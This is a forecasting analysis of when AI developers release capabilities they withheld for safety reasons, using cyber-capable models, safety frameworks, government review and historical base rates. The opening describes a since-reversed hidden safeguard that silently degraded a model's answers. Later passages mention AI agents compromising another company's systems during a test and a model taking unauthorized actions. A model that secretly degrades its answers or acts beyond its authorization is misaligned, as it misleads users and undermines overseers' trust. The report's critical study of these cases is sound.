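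Anthropic's two reasons were that recent models could speed up their own development and that its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. Critics objected most strongly to the secrecy. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened it. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the passage, which Jonathon Ready had picked out of the card.

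In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the restriction because he thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons, whether safety or competition, to keep others from building frontier models with Fable. But he considered the concealment a serious mistake. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 11 June, two days after launch. It apologised and told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff." From then on, flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as in the other areas. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) also reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and have it ready sooner, with very few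 false alarms.

That explanation is plausible, but it leaves out that users can't report a false alarm that looks like an ordinary bad answer. Anthropic relies on reports of false alarms to narrow its classifiers, and without them outsiders could not have checked the claim that there were very few. The restriction still exists in visible form, and Fable models now send a narrow set of AI development requests to Opus 5.

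Hidden limits would also make forecasts harder to settle. If a developer secretly weakened a model's cyber answers, an outside tester would conclude that the model lacked the ability, even though the ability had been absorbed into the release. Anthropic disclosed its limits in the system card, but another developer might not.

### A test for "with safeguards"

Almost every commercial model has some kind of filter, so it tells a forecaster very little to hear that a release has safeguards. What matters is whether they apply to the capability that the developer withheld. A release should count as "with safeguards" for that capability if it meets four conditions:

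1. The developer has publicly described a measure that blocks, limits or monitors dangerous uses of this particular capability. A ban in the terms of service is not enough.
2. The measure is on by default for every public customer, in the apps and through the API, and customers cannot switch it off without the developer's approval.
3. There is evidence that it works. For a block, the best evidence is a large difference between scores with the safeguards on and off. For monitoring, the developer should at least say what it looks for and how it responds.
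4. The measure is in force on the date that the forecast specifies.

Monitoring can pass this test without preventing anything, so forecasters should state separately whether the release's safeguards block the capability or only monitor for misuse.

Fable 5 meets the conditions for exploit writing. Anthropic described the classifiers, ran them on every request, and showed that the model made no progress on offensive tasks with them in place. Fable 5 still meets the second condition when automatic model switching is turned off, because a flagged request then pauses the conversation and Fable doesn't answer it.

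Fable 5.1 passes for exploit writing, which Anthropic continued to block, but may not pass for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic removed the block on that ability, and its 30-day retention of traffic does not meet the second condition because eligible businesses are exempt. Unless Anthropic has another measure in place for all customers, the withheld ability to find vulnerabilities returned without safeguards.

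GPT-5.5 probably passes for exploit writing too, but the evidence is much weaker than a full set of scores. OpenAI published one example in which the default version refused and the verified version complied. Opus 4.6 would fail because it had no blocking cyber safeguards.

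## What decides when a withheld model is released

Even after safeguards pass this test, a general release requires that the developer accept the remaining risk, the government not object, and the developer want to launch now rather than later. The release comes on the first day all three conditions hold, so good news about safeguards changes the forecast very little if a government review is holding the model up.

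Suppose a developer has an 80% chance of being satisfied with its safeguards by the end of March. If it is satisfied, there is a 90% chance that the government allows the launch, and if the government allows it, an 85% chance that the company launches by the end of March. The chance of a release by then is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 61%, which is lower than any of the three figures.

The 90% and the 85% are the probabilities if the earlier conditions hold. Safeguards good enough to satisfy the developer are also more likely to satisfy officials, so a forecaster who estimates each condition separately and multiplies the estimates will usually get too low a probability.

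Competition affects releases through the listed conditions, by making a developer more eager to launch and perhaps more willing to accept risk. It is not a separate condition because no release strictly depends on it.

### The developers' own rules

The large developers publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger levels, neither of which rules out a general release. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

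OpenAI first applied the Critical level in the summer of 2026, to a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) explains that a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

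In the same document, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It planned to release the model to the public soon, but to offer access for advanced cyber work first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Because Astra had received the highest danger rating, OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release by some weeks. It had also stopped some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a cyber test compromised another company's systems. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

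OpenAI evidently applies a stricter standard for "sufficiently minimized" to more capable models, so safeguards that were enough for one release may not be enough for the next. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models have other safeguards besides refusals, so neither figure measures the whole system.

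Anthropic's rules leave more to its judgement than they once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) describes the new version as built around published safety goals and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models it has deployed. An April revision clarified that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require it. Another revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside review of the reports. The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also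 has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic said it released Fable 5 because it had become confident in its safeguards. An outsider could not have worked out the 9 June release date from the policy.

Google DeepMind has a more formal release process. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risks. For a model that reaches one of these levels, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, the company prepares a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve the safety case before the model becomes generally available. The process is clear, but the people who run it work for the company that wants to sell the model.

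Safety frameworks are poor guides to when a withheld model will be released. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The paper found that vague commitments made company decisions hard to predict. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" about steps as large as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had a veto. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, so the scores are out of date, but the commitments still depend heavily on words such as "sufficiently" and "acceptable". California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This gives the commitments some legal force, though Stelling and colleagues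 note that the law leaves it unclear what counts as a violation.

A danger rating should therefore lower forecasters' probability of a general release in the next few weeks much more than their probability of one within a year. It should also raise their probability that the eventual release blocks the dangerous ability for the public. The Astra case supports both adjustments, but it is a single case. A developer's announcement that its safeguards are now sufficient is more useful than the framework itself, because that is the condition outsiders find hardest to judge.

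### A rival with the same ability

By May 2026, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards, and its ability to carry out cyberattacks was almost the same as Mythos Preview's. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 completed a full simulated attack on a company network in two of ten runs, and Mythos Preview in three of ten. Ten runs are too few to rank them, because two models that each had a one-in-four chance of success per run would get different scores in about four out of five such comparisons. GPT-5.5 had also scored slightly higher on the institute's expert-level tasks.

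Withholding a model protects defenders only while attackers have nothing comparable. Once they do, the argument for withholding weakens, because the developer keeps losing sales for a smaller gain in safety. There is still some reason to withhold the model, because attackers must get past the safeguards on any comparable public model, such as OpenAI's on GPT-5.5, and a second public model gives them another set to try.

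Anthropic released Fable 5 about a month after the institute's results. It cited its safeguards as the reason, and the timing alone is not enough to tell whether competition mattered too. Launching with a crude biology classifier suggests Anthropic was in a hurry, but that classifier erred by blocking too much. If competition had pushed Anthropic to lower its safety standard, the classifier would more likely have blocked too little.

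Later events show that companies can slow down while a close rival carries on. In August, OpenAI paused some model work over Astra's cyber risks, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that the two might end up on different release timelines. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training too. It had also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

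Competition can also affect releases through developers' own rules. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry. Under such a rule, a rival's launch makes a developer's model seem less dangerous even though the model hasn't changed.

Parity is a good reason to expect an earlier general release, mainly one with the dangerous ability blocked. It is much weaker evidence about whether the developer will open the ability to everyone, because OpenAI had not done that with GPT-5.5 either. It would be stronger evidence if a rival opened the ability to everyone, or published a comparable model that anyone could download and run without filters.

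### Early access for defenders as a game

Competition pushes towards an early release, but there is also an argument for giving defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents this argument as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision and the others respond. An AI developer with a new model moves first, and the other players are a defender, who repairs software flaws, and an attacker, who exploits them.

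The developer chooses how many weeks to withhold the new model from the attacker. A delay of zero weeks is a public release, which gives both sides the model at once. During any longer delay, the defender has the new model while the attacker has only the previous one. The developer can also impose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model throughout.

The other two players, a defender and an attacker, then race over each flaw. In each one-week round, the defender can take one step: find the flaw, write a patch, test it or ship it. The attacker can find the flaw, write an exploit or use it, and can also take a shortcut by working out the flaw from a patch the defender has shipped. Shipping a patch and using a finished exploit always succeed, while every other step succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model. Each week the attacker uses an exploit, it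 does damage in proportion to the share of users who have not yet installed the patch, which takes nine weeks to reach everyone.

The developer wants to limit the damage, but waiting costs it money. Its payoff is

*U = u − c × w*

where *u* is the defender's welfare (a negative number, made up mostly of damage), *c* is the cost of withholding the model for one week, and *w* is the number of weeks.

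Early access helps because the defender has more steps to complete than the attacker. A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average, and the expected time for the whole job is the sum of these averages. The table applies this to a single flaw, using the study's probabilities and leaving out the shortcut through shipped patches.

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
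|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides get the better model, both work faster, but the attacker's lead doubles from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender gets it, the defender ends up a week and a half ahead, provided the exclusive access lasts long enough. There is some evidence that defenders can use such a head start, since Mozilla found and fixed 271 Firefox vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

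For the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, in the case with two flaws, the best period of early access for defenders was 24 weeks. It cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under an immediate public release to 0.27. Landolt and colleagues also varied the success probabilities at random for four successive model upgrades. Some early access for defenders was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the upgrade.

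The length of the window is much less certain. With one flaw instead of two, the best window for Mythos Preview fell to 12 weeks. Five copies of GPT-5.1, each told to play a different security expert, estimated the success probabilities, so their errors are probably similar. The penalty for waiting isn't based on data either. The study set it at a value where the best window was neither zero nor the maximum.

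For forecasting, the game's weakest assumption is that there is only one developer, which can keep the attacker a generation behind for as long as it chooses. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. After that, only OpenAI's safeguards kept attackers from using a comparable tool, and Anthropic could not restore the gap by withholding Mythos Preview longer.

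The game also treats a public release as giving the attacker the full ability, with no safeguards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 after nine weeks, well short of 24, but continued to block exploit writing, so it lifted the restriction on the model early while keeping the one on the ability. The game supports a forecast that developers will often give defenders early access when a new model is much better at attacking, but not that a general release will follow after 168 days.

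### Permission from the government

An executive order in June 2026 made the US government a second party whose objections could stop a release. The order set up a process for what it called "covered frontier models". According to Statement's *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause*, the government would have access to such a model for up to 30 days before the developer released it to trusted partners, and would have a say in who those partners were. Because the review comes before the restricted release, it can delay access for vetted users as well as the public.

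The order called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the same month, the Commerce Department used compulsory powers to impose the export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

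Fable 5 was unavailable to the public for nineteen days, and because of the stricter cyber classifier, customers could do less with it in July than on launch day. Because a release can be reversed, a forecaster estimating availability on a particular day has to multiply the probability of release by the probability that the model is still on sale. One suspension in Anthropic's five public launches from June to November is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but it shows that the risk is not zero. The risk is probably highest in the first days after launch, when outsiders can first attack the safeguards.

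On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved organisations. It released the model generally 13 days later, on 9 July. A forecaster who saw the short list of users and expected a nine-week wait, as with Mythos Preview, would have been about seven weeks too late. The wait is likely to be much shorter when the government requests a limited preview of a model that the developer already considers fit for the public than when the developer thinks its safeguards are inadequate.

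A law could make this condition more predictable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting the government block commercial releases that pose an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined administrative process. Until Congress passes a similar law, a forecaster should assign some probability to a sudden order like the one in June, even after a developer has announced a launch.

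### Deliberate delay

A developer can also wait voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies should slow down enough to develop the technology safely, though he still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. He announced several measures at Anthropic, two of which affect release forecasts in very different ways.

One factor is a pause in general releases. Anthropic had recently stopped releasing new frontier models to the public "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". It had found that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. The pause delayed some launches and has no set end date. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, so the pause applies to models after it.

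The other is a delay in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. Anthropic pushed the start back at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

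The six-week delay applies to a model whose pretraining has not begun. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei on the release pause, but its headline and opening apply the six weeks to the public release, so a reader might expect the next Claude model in mid-January. A model that Anthropic has already trained could come out earlier or later than that, depending on the classifiers.

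Anthropic limited employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Neither step directly blocks a public launch.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reported the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought the group's model slightly underestimated the effect. The figure is much smaller than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

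The 14-day wait would have more effect if Anthropic kept to it. The group's median estimate is that it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei would like the law to require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay those milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. All these estimates are highly uncertain.

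They also concern when dangerous abilities will exist, not when the public will get them. For the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed, a forecaster should start with a delay of six weeks rather than two or three days based on Lifland's estimate, then make some allowance for faster work later on and for a further extension. The postponement should make no difference for a model that has already finished pretraining.

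The release pause matters most for questions with close deadlines. While it lasts, the chance that Anthropic publicly launches a new frontier model in any given week is close to zero, but that chance could rise sharply once the classifiers are ready. The pause should therefore greatly lower the probability for a question that closes at the end of December, but only slightly change it for one that closes at the end of 2027. Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to finish the classifiers, and it retrained its biology classifier within two months of launching Fable 5.

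The withheld ability could still return in a new version of a cheaper Anthropic model, because the pause applies to frontier models and Anthropic might not count that version as one. But Opus 5.5 was about as capable as Fable 5.1 on most work, so the next Opus model could easily fall under the pause too. The pause does not bind rivals, so it should lower the probability that any developer will offer the ability to the public by less than it lowers the probability that Anthropic will.

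## How often withheld capabilities have returned, and how soon

Six cases since 2019 are similar enough to give a base rate for withheld capabilities. In all six, the developer later built the capability into a public release, but developers let the public use it in only three.

### Which cases count

A case belongs to the reference class if a developer showed that a model had some ability, publicly declined to release that ability generally, and gave risk as a reason. The last condition excludes models withheld only because they were expensive or unfinished, since releasing those doesn't require solving a safety problem.

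Several well-known delays fail this test. OpenAI demonstrated image generation in GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and released it on 25 March 2025, but had always presented it as an upcoming feature. In July 2025, the company announced a model that had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It described the model as experimental research and said the public would have to wait months for it. The government requested GPT-5.6's 13-day preview, and with GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI mostly withheld permission rather than capability. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model for approved customers, would qualify only if it could do something dangerous that the company's public models can't.

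Six cases remain. The waits below run to 5 December 2026 where the public still cannot use the ability.

| Withheld ability | Date withheld | In the developer's own general release | Public use | Safeguards | Rival's public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent long text: GPT-2, OpenAI | 14 Feb 2019 | 5 Nov 2019 (264 days) | After 264 days | None that block use | August 2019 |
| Photorealistic images: Imagen, Google | 24 May 2022 | 1 Feb 2024 (618 days) | After 618 days | Content filters, watermark | August 2022 |
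| Voice copying: Voicebox, Meta | 16 June 2023 | 11 Dec 2023 (178 days) | After 178 days, own voice only | Live voice check, watermark | Already available |
| Voice copying: Voice Engine, OpenAI | 29 Mar 2024 | Date unclear (under 981 days) | Not after 981 days | Customer approval | Already available |
| Voice copying: VALL-E 2, Microsoft | June 2024 | 2 June 2026 (about 724 days) | Not after about 910 days | Customer approval, consent rules | Already available |
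| Exploit writing: Mythos Preview, Anthropic | 7 Apr 2026 | 9 June 2026 (63 days) | Not after 242 days | Classifiers, fallback | April 2026 |

### GPT-2, the earliest case

OpenAI's GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. Given an opening, it could continue for a page or more, and about half its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the model, its training data and its training code because people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The company published a version less than a tenth of the size instead.

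OpenAI called withholding the model an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not withholding the model was correct, and warned of the risks of hinting at dangers without evidence.

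In May, OpenAI switched to a staged release of GPT-2, in which it would publish progressively larger versions and share the biggest ones with selected partners in the meantime. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. By then, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had published a full-size copy. One of its partners had found that 72% of people in one test group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious, but it still planned to publish the full model within months unless a partner's findings or actual misuse changed its mind.

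OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI reported five findings, two of which supported release. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The other three findings did not support release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown, for four ideologies, that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which was not enough to rely on by itself. The field also had no agreed standards for studying bias in language models.

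OpenAI released GPT-2 without solving the problem it had raised in February. Nothing in the release could stop a user from generating fake news, and OpenAI could not take the weights back once people had downloaded them. Staged release also made the last step look small, because OpenAI compared the full model with one it had published in August. The increase over the May version, which scored 6.07, was more than four times as large. Other developers had also released larger models since August, and OpenAI said it was finishing the process partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

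GPT-2 is good evidence that a developer may release a withheld model once the feared harm fails to appear and other developers catch up, but we can learn little from it about how long safeguards take to build.

### Borderline cases among images and voices

Google's refusal looks more like Anthropic's. Google Research's *Imagen* cited social bias in the training data and the risk of misuse as reasons for keeping its image generator private, and ruled out public use "without further safeguards in place". Silicon Republic's *Google unveils its competitor to OpenAI’s text-to-image model* (2022) appeared on 24 May, so the starting date in the table may be a day or so late.

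The end of the wait is harder to date. In 2023 Google Cloud called Imagen "generally available with an allowlist", which means customers still needed approval. That October, Google offered image generation to American adults who joined an experiment (*New ways to get inspired with generative AI in Search*). Counting the experiment as a general release gives a wait of about 500 days. The table uses the later date in *Google Bard Adds Imagen 2 Image Generation* (2024), when people in most countries could use the successor model through Google's chatbot. By then Google had added an invisible watermark and filters against violent images, sexual images and pictures of named people, according to *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*.

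Meta's Voicebox could match a speaker's style from a two-second recording. *Introducing Voicebox* (Meta, 2023) cited "potential risks of misuse" as the reason for withholding the model and its code. The ability returned in a public demo of Voicebox's successor, Audiobox. To deter impersonation, the demo required users to read aloud a rapidly changing prompt, so that they could not submit an old recording of someone else (Meta, *Audiobox*, 2023). In VentureBeat's *Meta unveils Audiobox, an AI that clones voices and generates ambient sounds*, the reporter found the copy of his voice "eerily similar". Meta banned commercial use, gave the model itself only to researchers it had chosen, and had taken the demo down by February 2026. The demo counts as a return here because people could use it without Meta's approval, though a stricter forecaster could exclude it.

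Voice Engine and VALL-E 2 have returned only for vetted users. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Testing AI-Generated Voice Mimicry in Limited Private Preview* (2024) described Voice Engine as a limited test while OpenAI worked on guardrails. More than two years later, OpenAI tells developers that its speech models can copy a voice from a short recording, but it restricts this to "eligible customers", citing safe use. The ability is therefore in models that any developer can pay to use, though it is unclear which release first included it.

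VALL-E 2 barely meets the entry rule. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* rules out a product or wider access and names impersonation as a risk, but it does not explicitly say that the risk is the reason. Two years later, Microsoft launched MAI-Voice-2, a speech model with a library of licensed voices. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) states that the model can also copy a voice from 5 to 60 seconds of audio. Customers must apply for that feature, according to Microsoft's *MAI Voice 2 Model Card*.

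The coding of VALL-E 2 could change if an earlier Microsoft release counted as its return. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) records that the company published a speech generator for anyone to download on 25 August 2025, then removed the code eleven days later because people had used it in ways Microsoft had not intended. VibeVoice is not counted as a return because Microsoft presents it as a tool for long conversations among several speakers, not as a successor to VALL-E 2. If it did count, the public would have had the ability after about 440 days.

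### The share that returned

All six abilities reached a general release, so the plain share (the number of returns *k* divided by the number of cases *n*) is 100%. Six cases are too few to justify a forecast of 100%, because if the true rate were 80%, all six would still return about one time in four. With a single case, the plain share can only be 0% or 100%, whatever the true rate is.

A more cautious estimate is

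*(k + 1) / (n + 2)*

which is the same as adding one imaginary return and one imaginary failure to the record. It follows from treating every possible rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely before seeing any cases. The extra pair matters a lot when there are few real cases and hardly at all when there are hundreds.

The formula gives 7/8, or 88%, for absorption, with a 90% range from about 65% to 99%. Public use has followed in three of six cases, so the formula gives it 4/8, or 50%, with a 90% range from about 23% to 77%.

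Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula treats the six cases as independent, and three of them concern voice copying. OpenAI and Microsoft face the same worry about impersonation, and both approve customers one at a time. If their choices amount to a single decision, there are fewer than six independent cases.

### Waiting times, with unfinished cases included

The three withheld abilities that the public can now use took 178, 264 and 618 days to return, an average of 353. That average is too low as a forecast because it leaves out the abilities that are still withheld. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning that the wait is known only to be longer than the time observed so far. It would also be wrong to count them as permanently withheld, especially exploit writing, which Anthropic has withheld from the public for only 242 days.

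At each return, the Kaplan–Meier method calculates the fraction of capabilities still under observation that stayed withheld, then multiplies it by the fractions from earlier returns. The calculation includes censored cases until their observation ends, without counting them as returns.

| Day | What happened | Cases observed until then | Fraction still withheld at this step | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
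| 178 | Voicebox's ability returned | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 242 | Observation of exploit writing ends | 5 | No change | 83% |
| 264 | GPT-2 returned | 4 | 3/4 | 63% |
| 618 | Imagen's ability returned | 3 | 2/3 | 42% |
| About 910 | Observation of VALL-E 2 ends | 2 | No change | 42% |
| 981 | Observation of Voice Engine ends | 1 | No change | 42% |

The chance that the public can use a withheld ability is 100% minus the last column. It is 17% after six months, 38% after a year and 58% after two years, and it first passes 50% on day 618. The one-year figure is very rough, with a standard error of about 21 points, so plausible values run from near zero to about 80%.

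The same calculation can forecast the return of an ability that has already been withheld for some time. Exploit writing has been withheld for 242 days. The running product is 83% at day 242 and 63% at day 365, so the chance that exploit writing returns in the four months between is 1 − 0.63/0.83, or about 25%. This estimate depends entirely on GPT-2, the only case that returned between those days. It is also probably too high, because Kaplan–Meier assumes that a censored case has the same prospects as the others, and Anthropic has more reason to fear working exploits than OpenAI had to fear fluent text.

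Absorption into a general release is faster. Three of the six abilities were in a general release within a year, and Voice Engine's may have been too, so the estimated chance of absorption within a year is between 50% and 67%.

The table counts Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits and treats the case as censored. If it instead counted the ability to find flaws, which Opus 5 made available to every customer after 108 days, the case would be a return and the one-year estimate for public use would rise from 38% to 50%.

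### Changing the entry rule

A forecaster may think speech and image generators are too unlike Mythos to be useful comparisons. Limiting the reference class to dangerous abilities in general-purpose models leaves only GPT-2 and Mythos Preview. Including delays for cost or unfinished work adds GPT-4o's image generation, which took 316 days to be released, and the olympiad model, whose level OpenAI's public models have since passed.

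| Reference class | Absorbed | Cautious estimate | Public use | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models only | 2 of 2 | 75% | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| The six cases | 6 of 6 | 88% | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Six cases plus two delays | 8 of 8 | 90% | 5 of 8 | 60% |

The estimates for absorption are high in every version and differ mostly because of sample size. The narrow class is too small to estimate waiting times reliably. After exploit writing drops out on day 242, only GPT-2 remains, so its return on day 264 raises the estimated chance of public use to 100%.

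In the wide class, the one-year estimate for public use rises to between 42% and 56%, depending on the date used for the return of olympiad-level mathematics. That increase should not carry over to a dangerous ability, since the two extra cases returned because OpenAI finished building something it had always meant to sell.

Decisions about borderline cases affect the estimate about as much as the entry rule does. If the Audiobox demo doesn't count as public use, the total falls to two cases of six and the cautious estimate to 38%. If VibeVoice counts as VALL-E 2's return, the total rises to four and the estimate to 63%. With only six cases, a forecaster should calculate the estimate both ways.

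### When a rival gets there first

All these waits measure how long the developer that withheld a capability took to release it. They are much shorter if any company's product counts. Language models larger than GPT-2 were public after about six months. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, on 22 August 2022, 90 days after the press reported on Imagen. GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview within weeks.

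The public did not have to wait for voice copying. When Meta withheld Voicebox, SiliconANGLE (2023) noted that voice simulation had existed for years and that people had already misused it. The startup ElevenLabs was selling voice copying that same year. Because people could get the capability elsewhere, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft protected their reputations more than they protected the public by withholding their own versions.

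The rivals' products did not exactly match the withheld ones. A larger language model is not necessarily a better writer, and early Stable Diffusion followed complicated descriptions less faithfully than Imagen. Even so, forecasters should start with a much higher probability and an earlier expected date for a question about "comparable" ability from any developer than for one about the original company.

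Rivals may also offer the ability with weaker safeguards, especially when they publish the weights. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, published when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security executive Alex Stamos estimated that defenders had "something like six months" before downloadable models caught up at finding bugs. That matches the lag for GPT-2 and is twice the lag for Imagen, so it was a reasonable guess from past cases, though it covered only bug finding, which is one part of Mythos Preview's ability.

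### Missing cases and faster ones

Any count of withheld abilities misses those that developers never announced. Some of these later appear in ordinary products without comment, so omitting them makes returns look rarer than they are. Others never leave the company, and omitting them makes returns look more common. The second omission probably matters more, since a company has more reason to publicize an ability it hopes to sell. Chance also affects when the public learns of an ability. Platformer reported that the public first heard of Mythos Preview about two weeks before its announcement, when Anthropic accidentally leaked a draft blog post.

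The six cases also favor famous examples over obscure ones. They leave out two other text generators that OpenAI's August 2019 account mentions, Grover, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and HAIM, from the startup AI21 Labs. The makers of both held back the larger versions. A thorough search would turn up more, and people may remember GPT-2 partly because its release made the original warning look exaggerated. Microsoft also kept its first VALL-E private, but it is excluded because including it alongside VALL-E 2 would count one company's decision twice.

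In 2026, Anthropic took 63 days to put Mythos-class ability into a public product, while the four earlier cases with known dates took from 178 to about 724 days. There are good reasons to expect shorter waits now. Google and Meta announced Imagen and Voicebox as research and had no products ready to use them, whereas Anthropic already had classifiers it could extend and customers paying for its models.

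Some of the apparent speed reflects how recent the 2026 cases are. An ability withheld in April 2026 cannot yet have taken 300 days to return, so anyone who counts only the abilities withheld in 2026 that have already returned will find only short waits. A forecaster can avoid this bias by entering every ability in the table on the day its developer withholds it and keeping it there even if it has not returned, as with exploit writing. With one case from 2026, a forecaster can reasonably shorten the estimate for absorption below the historical record. The same case gives no reason to shorten the estimate for public use, because Anthropic still blocks exploit writing after 242 days.

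## How often flagship models are released

If no public model has a withheld capability yet, the capability usually arrives with a new flagship, which is a developer's most capable public model. Since August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each launched a new flagship about every ten weeks, while Google's launches have been much less regular.

### Release dates since mid-2025

Most of the dates below come from the developers. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list the Claude launches up to Opus 5.5, and its announcement of Fable 5.2 is dated 9 November. Google (2026) keeps a changelog for its Gemini models, which Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces up to December. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) give the dates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. Two more OpenAI dates come from the press. 9to5Mac reported that GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and *OpenAI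 launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates GPT-6.2 to 17 November.

On 3 September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra only to a limited set of organisations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The next day, the model began reaching Business customers and people on the $100 and $200 monthly plans (Hall, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The table uses 4 September as the release date because it was the first day people could get the model just by paying.

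A new generation here means that the developer changed the whole number in the name. Everything else counts as a point release.

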